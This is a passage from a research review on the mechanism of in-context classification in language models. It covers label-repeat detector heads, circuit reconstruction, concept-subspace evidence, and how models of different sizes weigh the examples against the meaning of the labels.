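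Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect that a label has occurred before, and later heads collect this information at the last arrow as a single direction. When Gao and Gao added this direction to prompts without repeated labels, the sink's score in three strong readers fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels' scores, and the readers moved attention from the sink to the labels. Random directions changed the relative score by at most 0.2 nats.

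It is less certain how much the switch controls the answer. Removing its direction from the query vectors of the twenty readers undid only a quarter to a third of its effect on Qwen's margin. The switch's strength also varies between models. Without repeated labels, Qwen still outputs a label on 10% of prompts and Llama on 67%. Removing the repeat detectors affected the answers as predicted only in Qwen. It is also unclear whether the paired prompts isolate the effect of repetition. In the example Gao and Gao print, two food sentences share a label in one version and have different labels in the other, so the versions differ in whether the labels are consistent as well as in whether they repeat.

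A vision-language model shows a similar jump in accuracy from one example per class to two. In *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) had Ministral 3 3B sort images into three classes with invented names. Its accuracy was 34.4% with one example per class, about chance, and 77.2% with two. They did not look for a repeat signal, but one would explain this pattern.

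### Rebuilding the circuit

Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they identified as important could produce the answer without the others. At the last arrow, they kept 79 of Qwen's 1,152 heads working and replaced the output of the rest with values from other prompts. Between half and three quarters of the margin remained, depending on the labels and the replacement values. With 189 heads kept, the margin was higher than in the complete model because the replaced heads included more opposing ones. Because the test left the label tokens untouched, it supports the account of how the model reads its labels but not the account of how it writes classes into them.

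Gao and Gao also built a three-layer attention network by hand, without training or MLPs. Its margin was 0.83 nats on prompts with repeated labels and 0.24 on prompts without them. When labels repeated, removing the repeat detector lowered the margin to 0.39, and adding its signal back raised it to 0.84. Like the other constructions, this network proves that the parts are sufficient but doesn't show that training finds them.

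Four-layer transformers with 3.4 million weights, trained on artificial sentences with hidden classes, learned to store the classes at the labels and to read them with one or two heads in the last layer. They did not learn the switch, which the task did not require because copying the matching label was always correct.

Gao and Gao then changed the training data so that copying gave the correct label only when labels repeated. In the other prompts, the correct label had not appeared and the network could not predict it. Four of five runs learned the task, with margins of about 9 nats when labels repeated and 2 when they did not. In three of the four, changing the repeat signal moved the answer much more than a random change did. So training can produce such a switch when copying is sometimes penalised. Gao and Gao suggest that language models acquired their switch for the same reason, which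 is plausible because most ordinary text contains no labelled examples.

### Classes the model must already represent

The circuit can only match classes that the model has recognised in the individual sentences. The model never learned to label by some features, including word parity, the third letter of a word and rules about digits, however many examples the prompt contained. A linear probe could not read any of these features from the model's activations at the arrow. It could read language and topic, which the model did learn to label by.

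To check whether the missing class was the obstacle, Gao and Gao added a class direction by hand to the matching labels and to the query. Accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Adding the direction to only the labels or only the query, or adding a random direction, had almost no effect. The added direction marks which examples match the query, which is the hardest part of the answer. The result therefore shows that the later heads can use a class when it is present, but not that a missing class is the only reason the model fails. Gao and Gao call the link correlational.

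In this kind of in-context learning, the model selects a feature it learned in pretraining and attaches a new label to it. De Senneville and colleagues found something similar with images. The features that separate the classes formed equally well when the examples had random labels, so the labels did not help create them.

### Vote, class average or gradient step

Gao and Gao describe the mechanism as retrieval, with no step that resembles a gradient update. They do not compare it with the prototype rule or work out what a gradient step would predict, so the comparison here is this report's interpretation.

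Of the classical rules, the matching network's vote is closest to what the language models do. Each label stays at its own position, and the readers weight it by a learned similarity between its sentence and the query. The tabular model TabPFNv2 also appears to vote in a late layer. The main difference is that the language models' similarity depends almost entirely on the class. Because the readers therefore weight all examples of a class nearly equally, a vote among individual examples usually gives the same answer as a comparison with class averages.

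Even with more varied examples, the two rules can be hard to tell apart. De Senneville and colleagues point out that, with inner products, a network can compute a prototype's score by averaging the similarities to individual examples, without forming the class average. Gao and Gao describe no token that stores such an average, which favours describing the mechanism as a vote.

Class averages of a model's internal vectors still classify sentences well. In Llama 3 70B, Cho and colleagues compared sentences' layer 34 vectors with class averages from 256 other examples. This classified 84.3% of sentences correctly, while the model's own answers with four examples were 66.2% accurate. When De Senneville and colleagues removed the 15 directions that best separated the class averages, their model's accuracy fell 12.9 points from 82.4%. Removing 128 random directions lowered it by only 1.9 points.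 The model therefore uses the features that separate the class averages, but it could be using them to take a vote among the examples rather than to compare averages.

Retrieval does not rule out a gradient step, because the first step from a neutral classifier is also a vote among the examples. Gao and Gao report no sign of a second step, which would need the error on each example, but they did not test for those errors directly.

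Gao and Gao's result for Qwen does not fit a plain vote. With three examples per class, replacing one example's sentence with one from the other class should reduce a vote's margin by at most half. The reported drop is 0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.23 in Llama, but 2.87 in Qwen, whose average margins with arbitrary labels elsewhere in the paper range from about 0.5 to 1.6. A model that learned from errors would give a contradictory example extra weight, which could explain Qwen's larger drop, but so could differences between the test prompts. Gao and Gao do not explain it.

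### Evidence from concept subspaces

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B on factual relations, such as a country and its capital, in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. Accuracy was 66.0% when the twelve examples in the prompt were consistent and 40.0% when they were scrambled. They then copied part of the query token's vector from the consistent run into the scrambled one. Copying 73 of its 4,096 dimensions raised accuracy to 60.5%, which closed 79% of the gap between the two conditions. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect.

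This result is consistent with Gao and Gao's claim that a few directions at the query can carry much of what the model takes from its examples. The experiment does not test how the information reached the query. Tang and colleagues made the change in layer 30 of 32, after most of the computation, and chose the directions based on the output vectors of the correct answers. The copied part may therefore contain the answer itself as well as the relation. Vectors in these directions grouped by relation and not by the wording of the prompt, which suggests that they do contain the relation.

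The effect was weaker on a task where the model had to infer from examples whether to translate into French or Spanish, with 92 dimensions recovering only 40.5% of the gain. Tang and colleagues' theory uses ridge regression as a stand-in for in-context learning, but their experiments do not test whether the model performs a regression. Their results are compatible with a vote at the label tokens and with several other mechanisms.

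### Meaningful labels and larger models

When labels are ordinary words, their meaning competes with the examples. In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) moved internal vectors between prompts that paired names with foods or sports. This changed the type of answer in every trial but transferred a specific pairing in only 62% of trials. Pairings transferred less often when the model's prior knowledge favoured another answer.

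Gao and Gao measured the competition by using "animal" and "food" as labels, first correctly and then swapped. Half the sum of the two margins gives the influence of the examples, and half the difference gives the influence of the labels' meaning. The table shows both influences, in nats, for four sizes of Qwen3.

| Weights | Correct words | Exchanged words | Influence of examples | Influence of meaning |
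|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Both influences grow with model size, but the influence of the examples grows faster. This gives a mechanical explanation for the 2023 finding that larger models follow flipped labels and smaller ones often ignore them. Models of all four sizes had readers, opposing heads and a working switch, so the change in behaviour required no new component. In the version of Qwen3-4B trained to follow instructions, both influences were about 2.5 times as strong as in the base model, and the same 189 heads still carried most of the influence of the examples.

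The circuit for word labels is less complete. The heads that Gao and Gao had identified using arbitrary labels kept only a quarter to a half of the examples' influence, and Gao and Gao had to add many more to account for most of it. Apart from the tests of attention with up to six classes, nearly all their experiments use two classes, short sentences, single-token labels and at most twelve examples. The largest model has 8 billion weights, small compared with today's leading models. They did not study long tasks, instructions or how models assign labels to many classes at once.
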